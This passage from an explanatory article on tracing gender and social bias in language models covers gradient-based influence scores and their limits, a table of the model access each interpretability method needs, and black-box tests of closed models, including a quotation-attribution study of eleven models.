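Here $z$ is a training text, $q$ is the nurse prompt followed by "she", $L_t$ is the model's loss and $\eta_t$ is the size of the training steps. The score is positive if learning from $z$ would also make "she" more likely after the prompt.

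A high influence score doesn't guarantee that the text contains the association. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three gradient-based methods by retraining small GPT-2-type models on controlled selections of text. The texts ranked as influential were relevant on average, but didn't always have the property under study. *Form Over Content* cites evidence that gradients reflect a text's format more strongly than its content, so the top result for the nurse prompt might be any sentence with "said that she". According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), influence scores in several recent studies corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the texts. None of these three papers concerns social bias, so it is still unknown how well the methods would trace a stereotype.

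### What outsiders can test in closed models

Almost all of this evidence comes from models whose developers publish the weights, and the evidence about training depends on the few developers who also publish their training data. The methods require different levels of access.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Comparing written answers | prompts and replies |
| Ratio of "he" to "she" | next-word probabilities, or many sampled replies |
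| Attention plots and probes | internal activations |
| Patching and switching off components | the ability to change activations during a run |
| Edge attribution patching | activations and gradients |
| Tests across training | saved checkpoints |
| Gradient-based search for training texts | weights and the training texts |
| Retraining on altered text | checkpoints, the optimizer's saved state and the training texts in order |

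For a closed model, outsiders usually have only the first two rows. If the company doesn't provide probabilities, outsiders can estimate them by running the same prompt many times. If the true share of "he" is 12%, an estimate from 1,000 replies that each contain one of the two pronouns would have a standard error of about one percentage point.

Tests run without access to a model's components can still identify causes in the prompt. If a researcher changes only the name on a résumé and the model's decisions change over many trials, the name caused the difference. Without access to the components, however, the researcher can't divide this total effect into direct and indirect effects.

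Carefully chosen prompts can also distinguish missing information from a failure to use it. *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 widely used models credit quotations to the right authors, using authors balanced for fame and demographic group. Accuracy differed considerably by the authors' race, gender and combinations of the two. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correctly named two similarly famous authors when asked directly, but left out one of them, Alice Walker, when asked indirectly. Because the model could identify Walker, missing information can't explain the omission. Finding the cause would require access to the model's activations.
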